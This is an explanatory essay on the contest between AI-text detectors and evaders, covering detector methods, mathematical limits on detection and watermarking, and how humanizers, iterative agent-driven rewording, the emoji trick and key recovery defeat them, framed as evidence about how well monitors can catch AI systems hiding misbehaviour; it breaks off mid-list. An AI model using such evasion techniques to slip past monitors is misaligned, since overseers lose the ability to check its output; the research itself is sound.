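# Contests between AI detectors and evaders, and what they predict about monitoring AI systems

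## How AI detectors work and how evaders respond

An AI detector is a program that tries to determine whether a text or other piece of work came from an AI system. Demand for detectors grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, which let anyone get a fluent essay in seconds. Teachers use them to check coursework, and editors use them to check submissions. Pangram, a commercial detector, now has integrations with Substack and Gmail. An evader is any person or program that changes AI output so that a detector misses it. The best-known evasion tools are humanizers, programs that reword AI text so that detectors classify it as human.

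### Statistical tests of predictability

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one, usually one of the likelier ones. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the probabilities after the word "President" were 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald". Text produced this way tends to contain fewer improbable words than human writing does. The difference is rarely enough to identify a single sentence as machine-written, but it adds up over a page.

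The simplest detector runs a text through a language model, averages how improbable each word was, and treats a low average as a sign that a machine wrote the text. The usual measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that appears. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.37 contributes about 1.0 and a token with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6.

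Predictable text is weak evidence of AI writing on its own, because people can write predictably too. Writers working in a second language often keep to familiar words and constructions. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. After ChatGPT had enriched the essays' vocabulary, they flagged only 11.6%.

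Odd requests cause the opposite mistake, in which a detector labels AI text as human. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A plain perplexity test measures how surprising the text is without the request that would make it predictable, so it misclassifies the passage.

Two well-known methods, both now mainly of historical interest, got more out of the same probabilities. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each text with near-copies of itself. A second model blanks out two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, fills the gaps afresh, and repeats this up to 100 times. The detector then computes

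*d* = log *p*(original) − average log *p*(near-copies).

AI text tends to lie near a local peak of the model's probability, so almost any small change makes it less probable and *d* is large. Small changes to human text may raise or lower its probability, so *d* stays nearer zero.

Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under the first model by the cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable the second model's predictions for the same text are under the first model. A strange topic raises both numbers, so the ratio changes much less than perplexity alone. Binoculars labels texts that score below 0.901 as machine-written, and the capybara passage scored 0.73.

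Both methods need probabilities from a model that resembles the one that wrote the text. *Decoding the AI Pen* (Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies often withhold these probabilities for commercial reasons. A detector then has to use an open model as a stand-in. The paper on *HLD*, a newer detection method, describes results as highly sensitive to the choice of stand-in. Some later tests, such as *AdaDetectGPT*, add a component learned from training data, which makes them more like the other main family of detectors.

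### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier starts with no theory of what AI text looks like. Its makers collect human texts and AI texts, label them, and train a neural network to tell them apart. Pangram and the current version of GPTZero, another commercial detector, both work this way. (GPTZero began in January 2023 as a perplexity tool and switched that autumn.)

The hard part is the training data. If the human samples are restaurant reviews and the AI samples are essays, the network will learn to separate reviews from essays. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes Pangram's remedy, which the company calls mirrors. For each human text, Pangram's engineers prompt a language model to write one on the same topic at the same length. They train a first classifier on these pairs and run it over a pool of about 28 million human documents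 from 2021 or earlier. Then they generate mirrors for the human texts it wrongly flagged and retrain with both. On documents held out of training, this process cut the share of human texts wrongly flagged from 2.29% to 0.02%.

GPTZero's engineers also collect complaints from users who dispute a verdict, and use clusters of similar complaints to decide what data to gather next. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the shortcuts a classifier could learn from public datasets, which the engineers have to clean out. In one collection of scientific papers, the human samples, unlike the AI samples, were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation. GPTZero's classifier sorts texts into human, AI and mixed, and also scores individual sentences.

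A classifier learns the difference between the samples it was trained on, so it may misjudge text unlike them, such as the output of a new AI model or humanizer, or human writing after people's habits change. It is also hard to say why a classifier flagged a particular text.

Other checks can work even when unmarked AI prose is indistinguishable from human prose. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that the AI company adds while generating the text, and anyone with the key can test for it. Supervision, such as exam proctoring, means watching the person do the work.

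### Thresholds and errors

Most detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of AI texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but can't raise either. Since a false accusation can do serious harm, researchers often choose a threshold that gives a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, and report the detection rate at that threshold.

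Both numbers depend on what counts as AI writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of human-written abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions. Those flags are correct if a university bans all AI help, but they are false alarms if it allows polishing.

Another common measure, AUROC, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DetectGPT reached 0.95 on fake news articles from one 20-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier test of its type. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no school could use. Adam and colleagues ran Binoculars on text from recent models and found that its AUROC was nearly the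 same on creative writing (0.82) as on essays (0.84). At a 1% false positive rate, though, it caught 22% of the AI stories and 42% of the AI essays.

Even a good detection rate and a low false positive rate do not tell a teacher how likely a flagged student is to have used AI. That also depends on how common AI work is. Take 1,000 essays and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human ones:

| AI essays among 1,000 | Detection rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
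|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 90% | 9 | about 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 9 | 77% |

The first two rows use the same detector. When 100 of the essays are AI-written, 9 of the 99 flags are wrong. When only ten are, slightly more than half the flags are wrong. In the third row, evaders have cut the detection rate to 30%. More AI essays get through, and the remaining flags are also less reliable, because evasion reduces the number of correct flags but not the number of false ones.

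### One round of the contest

Pangram's history illustrates one round of the contest between detectors and evaders. After the company released its classifier, humanizer tools spread. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) then audited 19 humanizers and paraphrasers for the company in *DAMAGE*. A version of their detector that had never been trained on humanized text caught every ordinary AI essay in their test but only 73% of the humanized ones. After they retrained it with humanized samples, it caught 97% of the humanized essays.

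The repair also raised the false positive rate from 0.27% to 3.4%, which suggests that part of the gain came from the new version flagging more readily. When the company set both versions to the same 5% false positive rate, the improvement was much smaller, from 95.7% to 98.3%.

Evasion then began to work again. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the evader. The agent wrote instructions for rewording AI abstracts, checked which results the detector flagged, revised the instructions and tried again. Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% to 27%. Karr and colleagues evaded detection even more often with an off-the-shelf humanizer, Undetectable AI. Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of the AI rewrites that had been run through it. However, Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewrites kept their scientific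 meaning, and the *DAMAGE* audit had placed an earlier version of the tool in its lowest quality tier, with typos and elementary-school prose.

By October 2026 Pangram had reached version 4. In *IdeaLens* (2026), its detection rate dropped by only 4.9 points on average across seven test sets that included disguised text. This result does not show how well it would detect text from a humanizer tuned to version 4.

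AI companies can also weaken detectors unintentionally by releasing new models. When OpenAI released GPT 5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram recognised AI involvement in 34% of the model's abstracts, after near-perfect results on older models. Pangram itself reported 99.5% on GPT 5.4 at the time, and the gap may come from differences in text length or prompts. Performance in Ren and colleagues' tests recovered with an update in May. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) likewise found that the share of AI-rewritten abstracts Pangram missed depended strongly on which model version had rewritten them.

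Ren and colleagues trace the evader's advantage to timing. The detector's maker has to release it first, and the detector then stays fixed until the next retraining, while the evader can respond at once. The evader doesn't need to know how the detector works, only to have a way to submit text and read the verdict, a way to reword the text, and the patience to keep trying. A student can edit by hand until the score drops, or pay for a humanizer. The main drawback may be lower quality. In the *DAMAGE* audit, GPT-4o rated text from even the best tier of humanizers as more fluent than the original in only 26% of comparisons.

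A detector's maker needs labelled samples of what evaders produce, but the texts that users submit have no labels. Buying samples can be cheap. Masrour and colleagues used no more humanized text than a basic one-month subscription to each tool allowed, and it made up 0.68% of their training data. Recent human writing is harder to get, because any text posted online since 2022 may contain AI writing, and detectors trained on older text become worse at recognising newer human writing. In a simulation by Ren and colleagues, a detector trained on abstracts from 2010 correctly recognised 86% of human sentences from that year and 73% of those from 2020. The researchers know of no remedy except paying people to write under conditions that rule out AI.

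### Why the contests bear on monitoring AI systems

AI developers use monitors (people or other models that review what an AI system does or writes) to catch misbehaviour. A system that learned to hide misbehaviour from its monitor would be in the same position as someone evading an AI text detector. Text detection is one of the few areas where both sides have had several years, and commercial reasons, to adapt to each other. The evidence comes in four kinds, each with its own limitation. A mathematical proof can cover every possible detector, including ones nobody has built, but it holds only under its assumptions. Ren and colleagues prove a ceiling on accuracy when human and AI writing overlap, but they had to train classifiers to find out that their own samples hardly overlapped. In a controlled test, researchers know who wrote each text and can measure error rates, but only for the detector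 versions and kinds of writing they chose. Adam and colleagues warn that results on data resembling the training set are too optimistic. Experiments in which both sides adapt come closest to the real contest, but the researchers decide how many rounds to run and what resources each side gets. Ren and colleagues ran three rounds, mainly on scientific abstracts. Field records cover real users with real stakes, but usually don't show who used AI. Karr and colleagues found that the detector Pangram flagged none of their published abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. They could not say how many of the later flags were wrong, because nobody knows which authors had used AI.

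## Mathematical limits on telling AI text from human text

The overlap between human writing and AI writing limits how well any detector can perform. Researchers measure this overlap with total variation distance (TV), which describes how far apart two probability distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. TV is 0 if people and an AI system produce every text with the same probabilities, and 1 if no text could come from both.

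### Total variation distance

Suppose a question has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Probability from a person | Probability from the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

TV is half the sum of the differences, which is 0.3 here. It is also the largest gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate that any flagging rule can achieve. Flagging only answer C achieves this gap of 30 percentage points, catching 50% of the AI's answers and wrongly flagging 20% of people's. Flagging B as well would raise both rates by 30 points and leave the gap unchanged.

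For real writing, the sum runs over every text that anyone could write, so nobody can compute it exactly, but it still limits every detector. Schnell expresses the limit as an error rate. When human and AI texts are equally common, even the best possible detector, using the exact distributions of both, would misclassify a share (1 − TV)/2 of them, or 35% in the example. Error-free detection requires a TV of 1, meaning that no text could come from both sources.

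### The ceiling on detection

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, applied this idea to AI detectors. Their simpler result follows directly from the definition:

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV.

They then derived a ceiling on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The formula can be derived by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is the area under this curve. The plot is a square with sides of length 1, and guessing gives the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A detector's curve can rise at most TV above the diagonal, so there is always a triangle above the curve, in the top left corner, with two sides of length 1 − TV. The triangle's area is (1 − TV)²/2, and subtracting that from 1 gives the bound.

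| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

When the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.5, a detector's AUROC can be as high as 0.875, yet every detector with a 1% false positive rate misses at least 49% of AI texts.

The best possible detector may fall well short of these ceilings. In the three-answer example, the ceiling on AUROC is 0.755 and the best detector reaches 0.695. The gap is much larger at a 1% false positive rate, where the ceiling is 31% of the AI's answers but the best detector catches only 2.5%, by flagging one in twenty of the C answers. Still, no tighter formula based on TV alone is possible, because Sadasivan and colleagues proved that for any distribution of human text there is some AI distribution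 for which a detector reaches the AUROC ceiling exactly.

The inequality also gives a minimum value for TV from a detector's results. If a detector catches 90% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate, then TV is at least 0.89 for the kinds of text tested. Poor results don't show that TV is low, since a better detector may exist. It is therefore much easier to show that human and AI writing differ than to show that they don't.

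John Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised the technical objection that computers do not make truly random choices. Software picks words using pseudorandom numbers, which a formula generates from a starting value called a seed. For a given prompt, a model can therefore produce only as many texts as there are seeds, a tiny fraction of what a person might write. Strictly speaking, TV is then almost 1 and the bound is useless. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no efficient program can exploit this difference without knowing the seed. They proved a version of the bound, with a negligible correction, for every detector that runs in feasible time. I find no gap in that reply for ordinary detectors, which have no access to seeds.

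### What more text can do

Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that detection becomes unreliable when TV is small. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that this may be too pessimistic, because a detector often has more than one text to analyze. Their main example is a social media account that may be a bot, where the detector can use hundreds of posts even though a single post may reveal almost nothing.

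Suppose that a feature appears in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts, and that the posts are otherwise alike. The gap for a single post, which Chakraborty and colleagues call δ, is 0.1. Flagging every post with the feature gives a detection rate of 55% and a false positive rate of 45%, which is barely better than guessing. A detector that checks 100 independent posts from each account, and flags the account if more than half have the feature, catches about 82% of bots and wrongly flags about 13% of people. With 500 posts, the figures are about 99% and 1%.

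The number of posts needed grows roughly as 1/δ². With *n* posts, the expected difference between a bot's count and a person's is *n*δ, while the random variation in each count grows as √*n*. The difference stands out once *n*δ is well above √*n*, which happens when *n* is well above 1/δ². If δ were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same accuracy would take 50,000 posts instead of 500. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, describe this growth as exponential, but under the paper's formula, halving δ only quadruples the number of samples.

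The 1/δ² rate, which Chakraborty and colleagues state as a minimum, is better read as the rate for hard cases, because some differences are much easier to detect. If 10% of a bot's posts contained an error message that no person would write, δ would again be 0.1, but 44 posts would be enough to catch 99% of such bots with no false positives.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier ceiling. It applies the same inequality to a collection of texts, and the TV between two collections approaches 1 as they grow, provided δ is above zero. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, giving a simple classifier two independent passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. They also estimated that the best possible AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.97 as the word sequences they compared lengthened from one word to six. This is weaker evidence, because they had only 500 human passages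 per dataset. Most six-word sequences in so small a sample occur once, so even two samples from the same writer would look very different by that measure.

Evidence accumulates much less within a single essay, because its sentences share a topic and an argument, so each one adds less new evidence than an independent post would. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent sentences and showed that the number required rises with the strength of the dependence. AI essays also contain stretches that anyone might write. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) gives "Thank you for your letter" as an example. If such stretches make up a share α of an AI text, the paper's main term for the number of sentences needed grows as 1/((1 − α)²δ²). When half the sentences in an essay are of this kind, detection therefore needs about four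 times as many sentences as when none are.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that a teacher can't reasonably ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. Even if a teacher has a term's worth of essays, pooling them helps most when the student used AI for all of them or none. If the student used it once, only one essay in the pool would be AI-written.

### Whether better models write more like people

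The bound becomes a forecast only if TV shrinks as models improve. Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, argues that it must. Developers train language models to predict human text, which reduces a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the human distribution and the model's. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, guarantees that

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

If KL goes to zero, TV does too, and detection becomes impossible.

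Pinsker's inequality is correct, but it gives little reason to expect the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text to become small soon. It guarantees a TV of 0.1 or less only if the KL divergence for the whole text is at most 0.02, which is an average of 0.00004 per token in a 500-token essay. A model could become far better at predicting words and still be nowhere near that level. TV might be small even when KL is larger, but the inequality wouldn't show it.

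Sadasivan and colleagues are more careful than Ganie. They call the link between better models and smaller TV an assumption, and they offer two experiments in support. In the first, they trained small neural networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, and larger networks matched the source more closely. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with the kind of web text it learned from. Computing TV over real sentences was infeasible, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. The estimated TV fell as the models grew. But merging tokens into five groups hides most of the ways texts can differ, so the TV between the actual texts could still be high when this estimate is low.

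There is a bigger problem with applying the GPT-2 result to current chatbots. GPT-2 is a base model, meaning that its developers trained it only to continue text. The companies behind modern assistants start with a base model and then train it further to be helpful, clear and safe. This post-training has a different goal from imitating human writing, and several studies suggest that it moves the output away from human text:

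- *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared base and post-trained models from the same families on the same human-written openings. The post-trained models' continuations had less word-for-word overlap with a large collection of human text.
- In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to the style of human writing in English.
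- In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector trained on eight variants of a model had its lowest accuracy, 97.33%, on the base version. It was perfect on some of the post-trained ones.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could make random choices with stated probabilities. For OLMo-2, an open model with a published version from each training stage, the total variation distance (TV) from the requested probabilities was 0.236 for the base model and rose to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 over three stages of post-training. Post-training made the model worse at matching a target distribution, but this evidence is more indirect because the figures don't measure distance from human writing.

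Studies differ on whether newer models write text that is harder to detect. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested language models as detectors and found text from Claude Opus 4.7 the hardest to classify (mean accuracy 72.8%) and text from Llama 3.3 70B the easiest (80%). However, accuracy depended more on the detector's recency than on the generator's. In *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector did better on newer generators, probably because its training data contained more text from similar models. Neither result measures TV, since a detector can fail because of its own weaknesses.

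So I would not infer from the bound that ordinary chatbot text is about to become undetectable. The bound limits the best possible detector, but developers might not train their models to match human writing. Someone who wants to evade detection has a reason to train a model that does, and could start from a base model, since detectors have judged base-model text to be human in some experiments. Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that attackers could also train a model to imitate a particular group of people.

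### Many kinds of human writing

This section has so far treated human text as a single distribution, but Schnell points out that no such distribution exists. A mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild sitting an exam write very differently, and a general-purpose detector has to handle both. Chakraborty and colleagues see this variety as helpful for detection, because it makes it hard for a model to match human writing as a whole. But an AI system's text can be far from human writing as a whole and still be close to the way some people write.

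Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies the TV inequality to one student at a time. For each student,

false positive rate ≥ detection rate − TV,

where TV is now the distance between that student's writing and the AI's. Take a detector that catches 80% of AI essays and a student whose writing is at a distance of 0.05 from the AI's. The detector must wrongly flag at least 75% of the essays this student writes. If 10% of students are that close, the average false positive rate is at least 7.5%, or about 750 false accusations among 10,000 students who each submit their own work.

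A smaller group could go unnoticed. If 1% of students wrote that much like the AI, the detector might wrongly flag three-quarters of their essays and add only 0.75 percentage points to the average false positive rate. It could therefore still pass a test that required a rate below 1%.

Protecting every student from false accusations also limits how many AI essays a detector can catch. If a university requires a false positive rate of at most 1% for each student, and the student whose writing is closest to the AI's is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. Garland proves a similar bound for groups, using the pooled writing of a group such as everyone on a degree programme.

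These results hold even if AI models never improve. A better detector can't get around them as long as it has only one essay to work from and no information about how each person normally writes. A university can change that by collecting earlier samples of each student's writing. It can also hold an oral exam, where, as Schnell notes, the examiner can choose each question based on the last answer. The TV bound still applies to the whole conversation, but the examiner can look for questions that a student who did the work would answer differently from one who didn't. Another option is a watermark, which increases the distance between AI text and every person's writing.

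The argument's weak point is its numbers, which Garland describes as illustrative. Nobody has measured how many students write within 0.05 of an AI system. Garland argues the figures are plausible, partly because early detectors wrongly flagged so many essays by non-native English writers, but those errors may have come from crude detectors instead of real overlap. Schnell cites a study of Graduate Record Examination essays in which purpose-built detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers. The overlap seems to have been small, at least for that task and that model. Garland expects more overlap on tightly constrained tasks, such as a 500-word summary of an article, than on personal reflections.

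### Predictions that need further assumptions

Chakraborty and colleagues' result supports the prediction that detectors will win by collecting more text, but only if δ stays fixed. An evader can try to reduce δ. In the example of the social media account, 100 posts were enough for a fairly useful test when the feature appeared in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human ones. If the evader brings those shares to 50.5% and 49.5%, the same test catches about 50% of bots and wrongly flags about 42% of people. The evader only needs to make δ small compared with 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of posts the detector will examine. The theorem doesn't show whether reducing the gap or gathering more text is easier in practice.

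The opposite prediction, that an evader can always rewrite AI text until it matches human writing, also depends on strong assumptions. In *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove such a result for a program that repeatedly picks a sentence, proposes another phrasing with the same meaning, and accepts or rejects it. A language model's scores determine which phrasings the program favours, and a number, β, controls how strongly it favours them. The evader estimates β from samples of human writing.

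Under these conditions, the distribution of rewritten texts approaches the human one. In the simplest case, where the score of each sentence doesn't depend on the others, the TV from the program's target after *k* attempts is at most

*n*·e^(−τ*k*/*n*),

where *n* is the number of sentences and τ is the share of proposals accepted. For a 20-sentence essay with half the proposals accepted, about 240 attempts bring the TV down to 0.05. There is a second source of error, because the evader has only an estimate of β. It shrinks with the square root of the number of human samples, so halving it takes four times as many.

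The critical assumption is that, for some value of β, the language model's scores reproduce the human distribution exactly, and that the same value works for every topic. Ponde and colleagues say that training the scoring model on human text does not guarantee this. If the scores are wrong, the basic procedure still converges, but to a distribution that a detector may be able to tell from human writing. The program must also be able to reach every acceptable version of the text by changing one sentence at a time, without splitting, merging or reordering sentences. The paper later relaxes the shared-β assumption by learning a rewriting rule directly from human examples.

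## Mathematical results on watermarks and their removal

Unlike the makers of other detectors, a company that adds a watermark controls the program that writes the text, so it can create a difference from human writing instead of having to find one. The evader still chooses the prompt, can edit the output, and may be able to switch to an unmarked model.

### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that many later researchers have extended or attacked. Before the model picks each token, the software does three things:

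1. It feeds the previous token and a secret key into a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list.
3. It adds a fixed amount to the model's raw score for every green token, and then draws the next token as usual.

Adding 2 to the raw scores of green tokens multiplies the odds of picking one by about 7.4, which raises a 50% chance to 88%. But if the model gives "Obama" a 99% chance of following "Barack", and "Obama" is red, the name still appears 93% of the time. The watermark therefore has the most effect when many different words could plausibly come next.

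The tester needs the key but not the model. They recreate the list for each position, count the green tokens *g* among all *T* tokens, and compute

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*)/√(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens in excess of the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that excess in text written without the key. If each word is one token, a 200-word text with γ = 0.5 would contain 100 green words by chance on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1.

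| Text | Green words | *z* | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 130 | 4.2 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| Same text after rewriting | 115 | 2.1 | about 1 in 60 |

A tester who flags texts with *z* above 4 wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 human texts. This threshold catches the original but not the rewritten version. To catch both, the tester would have to lower the threshold to about 2.1. Among 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves, the expected number of wrong flags would then rise from 0.3 to about 170.

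More text can make up for the damage done by rewriting, as with the social media posts in the previous section. If 57.5% of the words are still green, *z* returns to 4.2 in an 800-word text.

How much an evader must rewrite depends on how many earlier words the hash function uses. With one earlier word, each replaced word disturbs two scores, its own and the next word's. If the evader replaces a random share *r* of the words, about (1 − *r*)² of the excess of green words survives, so replacing 29% of the words halves it. If the hash used four earlier words, replacing 13% would halve it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) also describes short windows, meaning fewer earlier words, as more robust.

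Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from a small model. On average, 159.5 of the 200 tokens were green, and 98.4% of the passages scored above the threshold. Those that didn't were mostly predictable text, such as passages the model had memorised.

A watermark's false positive rate doesn't depend on how people write. A randomly drawn key makes about half of anyone's words green, so a student whose prose resembles an AI system's is no more likely to be flagged than anyone else. This removes the problem Garland identified for ordinary detectors. However, the company draws the key only once, so an author who keeps repeating a phrase that happens to be green could get a high score by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. The score *z* also relies on an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language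 Models* (2025) notes that false positives can be more common than the approximation implies.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token by a knockout tournament instead of raising the scores of tokens on a green list. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. In each round, a keyed function gives each candidate a random-looking score, and the higher score wins. If the scores are 0 or 1 and two different candidates meet, the winner has a 1 three-quarters of the time instead of half. A tester detects the watermark by averaging these scores over the whole text. Averaged over all keys, each candidate in a pair is equally likely to win, so every token keeps its original probability. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, the candidates are usually identical, in which case the tournament adds no signal.

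### Undetectable watermarks

A green list changes how often words appear, which might make the text worse. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) aims for a stronger guarantee, undetectability. A watermark is undetectable if no feasible test can distinguish the marked model's output from the original model's without the key, even after many queries. An undetectable watermark therefore can't cause any loss of quality that a feasible test could measure, because that test would distinguish the two models.

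The method replaces the random numbers that the model uses to choose words. Suppose the model writes only 0s and 1s. At each step the software takes one bit from a string called the seed and makes the output match it as often as the model's probabilities allow. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the output always matches. If the model gives 1 a probability of 0.9, the output can match only 60% of the time. If the model is certain of the next bit, the output matches half the time, as it would by chance. When the seed is random, the output has exactly the model's usual probabilities. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) describes the model as a noisy channel that takes in the seed and puts out a damaged copy of it, which is the text.

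If the company used the same seed every time, it could check whether a text resembles that seed, but every response would lean towards the same first word, the same second word and so on. A pseudorandom code avoids this by supplying a fresh seed for each response. The seeds look random to anyone without the key, but they share a hidden structure that the key holder can recognise even after damage.

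In Christ and Gunn's code, the key is a secret list of small groups of positions. In each seed, the bits in a group add up to an even number, apart from some deliberate noise. In unrelated text, about half of the groups have an even sum by chance, and in marked text more do. Smaller groups tolerate more errors. If 20% of the bits are wrong, a group of three still has an even sum 61% of the time, but a group of ten does only 50.3% of the time.

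Small groups are also easier for an attacker to find. Christ, Golowich and colleagues point out in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) that one image watermark uses groups of three in its most robust setting. The seed has 16,384 bits, so there are about 730 billion possible groups. An attacker with enough marked images could test every group and recover the key.

Hash-based schemes face a similar trade-off. According to Christ and Gunn, a hash window of ℓ bits tolerates errors in roughly 1/ℓ of the text, but repeated windows begin to reveal the pattern after about 2^(ℓ/2) samples. A window short enough to tolerate heavy editing therefore reveals the pattern almost immediately.

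Christ and Gunn proved that, with larger groups, their watermark is undetectable and survives random replacement of any fixed share of the bits below half, as long as the text is unpredictable enough. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain noisy codes are hard to distinguish from random strings. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that pseudorandom codes like these are also necessary, because any undetectable watermark that survives a given kind of damage contains one that survives it too. The paper also covers evaders who can submit texts to the detector, and *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) addresses a similar threat for images.

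### Inserted and deleted words

Deleting one word near the start of a text moves every later word by one position, so a detector that checks fixed positions checks the wrong words. Christ and Gunn handled random deletions, but only by assuming the text had little repetition. Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra then built a code that survives insertions and deletions chosen by an evader, but it needs far more unpredictability per word than ordinary prose has.

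In December 2025, Christ and colleagues published the first code made of plain bits that survives a fixed share of such edits, however long the text is. It works even against an evader who has the detection key. Its undetectability rests on a new conjecture, which researchers have had little time to attack. The share of edits it provably survives may also be tiny, because that share scales roughly with the seventh power of the text's unpredictability, so halving the unpredictability cuts it by a factor of about 128.

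*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on the older assumptions that Christ and Gunn used. Its codes also let a company publish the key for adding the watermark while keeping the detection key secret. However, the share of edits that its binary codes tolerate shrinks as the text grows. If the tolerated number of edits grew with the square root of the length, for example, a code of 10,000 bits would survive about 100 edits (1%), and a code of a million bits about 1,000 (0.1%).

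### The limit set by predictable text

No watermark can mark an answer that has only one acceptable form. If a user asks for the sentence about the quick brown fox, the model has no choices in which to hide a signal. The unpredictability of text is measured in bits of entropy, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Christ and colleagues estimate that ordinary text has about one bit of entropy per word.

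Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, use a simple example to show a limit on robustness. A model writes a long series of words, each either "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. An evader who changes up to half of the words can produce any of about half of all possible series. If the detector flags all of those, it flags at least half of all random series. No reliable watermark with one bit per word can therefore survive an evader who may change half the words.

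Mazor and colleagues also built a scheme that gets close to this limit for random changes. It needs one bit of entropy in only a fixed share of the words, and it survives random replacement of just under half of them. But real evaders don't choose replacements at random, and the version that also survives deletions needs further assumptions. Mazor and colleagues list Christ and colleagues' 2025 scheme as needing more entropy than Christ and colleagues state, probably because one group counts entropy per word and the other per bit of a word's binary encoding.

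An evader can also use the prompt to make the watermark easier to remove. In the "emoji attack", the user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. In a green-list scheme that uses only the previous token, the emoji determines the list for every real word, so after the deletion the detector scores each word against the wrong list. Mazor and colleagues note that designers can easily protect schemes like theirs against the basic attack, but that it's less clear how to handle variants such as emojis in random places.

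### The impossibility argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that strong watermarks are impossible. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the text. The theorem doesn't rule out the codes above because they are weak watermarks, which only have to survive a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits.

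The argument starts from the observation that an evader doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the original. A student needs an essay that would get the same grade, and it can make different points. The evader can find one as follows:

1. Make a small random change, such as blanking out a few words and having a weaker, unmarked model fill the gap.
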